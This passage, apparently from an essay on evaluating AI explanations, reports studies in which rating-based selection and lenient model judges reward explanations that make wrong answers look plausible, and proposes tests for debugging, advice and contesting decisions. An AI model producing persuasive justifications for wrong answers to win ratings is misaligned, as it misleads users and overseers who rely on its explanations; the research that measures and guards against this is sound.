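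Using ratings to choose or train an explanation method can do more harm than merely reporting them. Suppose two methods explain the answers of a program that is right in 80 of 100 cases. Method A's explanations look odd when the program has relied on something irrelevant, as it often does when it is wrong, while Method B's always look sensible.

| | Rating when the program is right | Rating when it is wrong | Average over 100 cases |
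|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Method B | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

A company that picks the method with the higher average rating will choose B, even though A is rated higher when the program is right. B's average is higher because it makes the program's 20 mistakes look reasonable. Reporting the ratings for right and wrong answers separately would reveal the problem, but this requires knowing which answers are right.

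When a system is trained on ratings, it repeatedly produces several explanations, raters score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more common. If raters cannot tell that an answer is wrong, an explanation that defends it well scores higher than one that exposes the fault. Faithfulness can also suffer, as it did in one of the PASTA project's examples.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2026) used people's ratings to choose which model would write their explanations. They were studying whether a language model could change people's minds about common sense. Four people compared arguments from four models and voted for the one that best explained an answer and was most believable. GPT-4o won and then wrote arguments for and against one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions. One question was where a person without a car might listen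 to talk radio in private, and the right answer was "bedroom".

People rated how plausible each answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The questions came from two collections, one about social situations and one about general knowledge.

| Answers | No argument | Argument in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Social situations, right | 4.10 | 3.84 |
| Social situations, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| General knowledge, right | 4.35 | 3.91 |
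| General knowledge, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less plausible. The gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers fell from 1.76 to 1.03 points for social situations and from 1.94 to 1.05 for general knowledge. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, people infer that it is merely plausible.

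The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, and for social situations the overall change could be due to chance. Palta and colleagues also did not test the models that lost the vote, so the results can't show that voting selected a more misleading model. The voters had found the arguments hard to tell apart. But the results do show that a model can win a vote for believability and also make wrong answers more convincing.

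### When language models are the judges

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models judge explanations instead. Lukassen and colleagues collected 2,730 judgements from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A program predicted the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris, SHAP scored the features behind each prediction, and the same two models turned the scores into prose. This kind of prose had scored well for quality in earlier tests.

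The same two models then did five tasks, with and without the prose. In one, they estimated how far each forecast was from the truth, and were right 41.7 per cent of the time with only the data and SHAP scores and 39.2 per cent when they also had the prose. In another, they predicted how the forecast would change if the most influential features changed. Their accuracy was 53.3 per cent without the prose and 57.9 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The prose did not reliably improve accuracy on any task, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest benefit.

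Lukassen and colleagues also report that the prose made the judges more confident regardless of its content. The clearest evidence comes from a task in which some judges received prose about the wrong week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without prose, 3.95 with prose about the right week and 3.90 with prose about the wrong week. Both increases were small, and the one for the wrong week narrowly missed statistical significance. On the other tasks, the prose itself had no clear effect on confidence.

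In the last task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted some of the data by making past electricity use look low in cold seasons and high in warm ones. The judges recognised 30 per cent of the forecasts from this data as unreliable without prose, but only 15 per cent with it. The prose described the SHAP scores for the corrupted data as though nothing was unusual. On ordinary data, the prose made almost no difference because the judges already called 95 per cent of forecasts reliable, so a test on ordinary cases alone would have missed the harm.

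The judges were language models meant to stand in for readers without technical training. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a study with people could establish how such readers would react.

Judges can also become more lenient without becoming worse at telling right from wrong. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models that handle both images and text judge 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about images, varying the explanations but not the answers.

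| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning text | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification misled the judges as much as an argument that used a persuasion technique. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. To separate leniency from skill, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If *W* is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *R* the share of right answers that it rejects, then

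$$d'=z(W)-z(R)\qquad\qquad c=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(W)+z(R)\bigr]$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. A higher *d′* means the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower *c* means it accepts more readily. For the averages in the table, a plain justification raises *d′* only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both values for each judge and also found a clear shift towards acceptance, while the change in *d′* could be due to chance.

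Generic text with no support for the answer made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations from other questions made them much stricter. The effect of explanations also varied between models. Two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not for every model.

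Developers use such judges to train other models as well as to evaluate them. Like a lenient human rater, a lenient judge would reward a model for attaching a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and it could do so millions of times.

Model judges may not err in the same direction as people. Palta and colleagues gave their questions to 17 language models, and supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. The arguments also raised the models' ratings of right answers, whereas people had lowered theirs. Before using model judges, researchers should therefore compare them with people on the same task, separately for right and wrong answers.

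### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research on explanations by whether it leads people to useful decisions they would not otherwise have made. The paper calls this actionability and assesses it on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, and validation is how good the evidence is that the action works. The claim "This could inform safety research" is low on both scales, while a method that identifies harmful training examples, with proof that removing them improves the model, is high on both. In one of the paper's examples, robotics researchers achieved the best results to date with only 33 per cent of the original training data.

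The proposal's standard is demanding because an action has to beat simpler ways of achieving the same thing. Orgad and colleagues cite a comparison in which changing the prompt or further training often controlled a language model better than methods based on its internal workings. They do not want to rule out exploratory research, which may become useful later.

They also argue that acting successfully on an explanation is evidence that it describes the model and not a quirk of the analysis. This holds only if the action would probably fail if the explanation were false. Suppose an explanation blames one component of a network for its rude replies, and the replies become politer after engineers remove it. If removing any component of that size makes the network write shorter and blander replies, the politer replies are not evidence for the explanation. The engineers need to remove other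 components for comparison and check that the rest of the network's behaviour stays the same.

Herrewijnen and colleagues apply the proposal to language models' self-explanations, which they consider highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very actionable. But they add that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they treat actionability as a complement to faithfulness rather than a replacement for it.

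The condition makes their proposal harder to carry out. They argue that the usual tests of faithfulness do not suit language models, so a developer who accepts both the condition and this argument has no agreed way to show that a self-explanation is safe to act on. They report no experiments but suggest several, such as measuring whether explanations lead to fewer harmful decisions to override a system.

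The condition is also too strong for some of the uses they recommend. They suggest that a language model could give a doctor the evidence for and against each diagnosis, as arguments to evaluate rather than a report of how the model reached a conclusion. These arguments must be true of the patient, but the doctor can use them safely even if they don't describe the model's computation.

When an action depends on how the model works, the claim it relies on has to be faithful to the model. Otherwise an engineer may repair the wrong component, or an applicant may pay off the wrong debt, because of a false claim about the model.

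### Tests for three purposes

An engineer debugging a model needs to find out what makes it go wrong. A good test plants a known fault, such as a coloured square that reveals the answer, and records how often engineers find it with and without the explanations. The engineers should also examine models that have no such fault, because otherwise a method that always points to something suspicious would look excellent. After a repair, the model should work on images without the square.

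*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US military's research agency, describes tasks such as finding bugs and spotting odd cases as promising tests of an explanation method. Satisfaction ratings can show that engineers find a tool unreadable, but engineers may like a tool most when it confirms a wrong first guess.

**Advice to users.** A doctor needs to decide when to follow a system's advice. Mueller and colleagues recommend measuring how well the person and the system perform together and separately. The test should use real or realistic cases and report separately how often doctors accept right and wrong advice. It should also include unusual cases, such as scans from a faulty machine, because the corrupted electricity data revealed harm that did not show up in ordinary cases. A useful comparison is with doctors who are told how accurate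 the system is but given no explanations. If the explanations are arguments about the patient, specialists should check whether they are true. If the system presents them as the reasons for its advice, they should also be tested for faithfulness.

**Contesting a decision.** A refused applicant needs to know which facts the program relied on, so that she can correct any that are wrong. The bank can check whether its notice names these facts without asking anyone's opinion, by changing those it names, alone and together, and running the program again. It should also change facts that the notice omits, in case one of them was decisive.

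Researchers could then test whether people can use the notice to find errors. They could give volunteers invented credit files, some with an error that caused the refusal, and count how many find the error with the bank's notice, with a notice based on a scrambled model, and with no notice. High satisfaction could be a bad sign, because an applicant who finds her notice complete and convincing has less reason to look for a mistake. A bank that chose its notices by satisfaction ratings might therefore end up with those that prevent the largest number of justified appeals.
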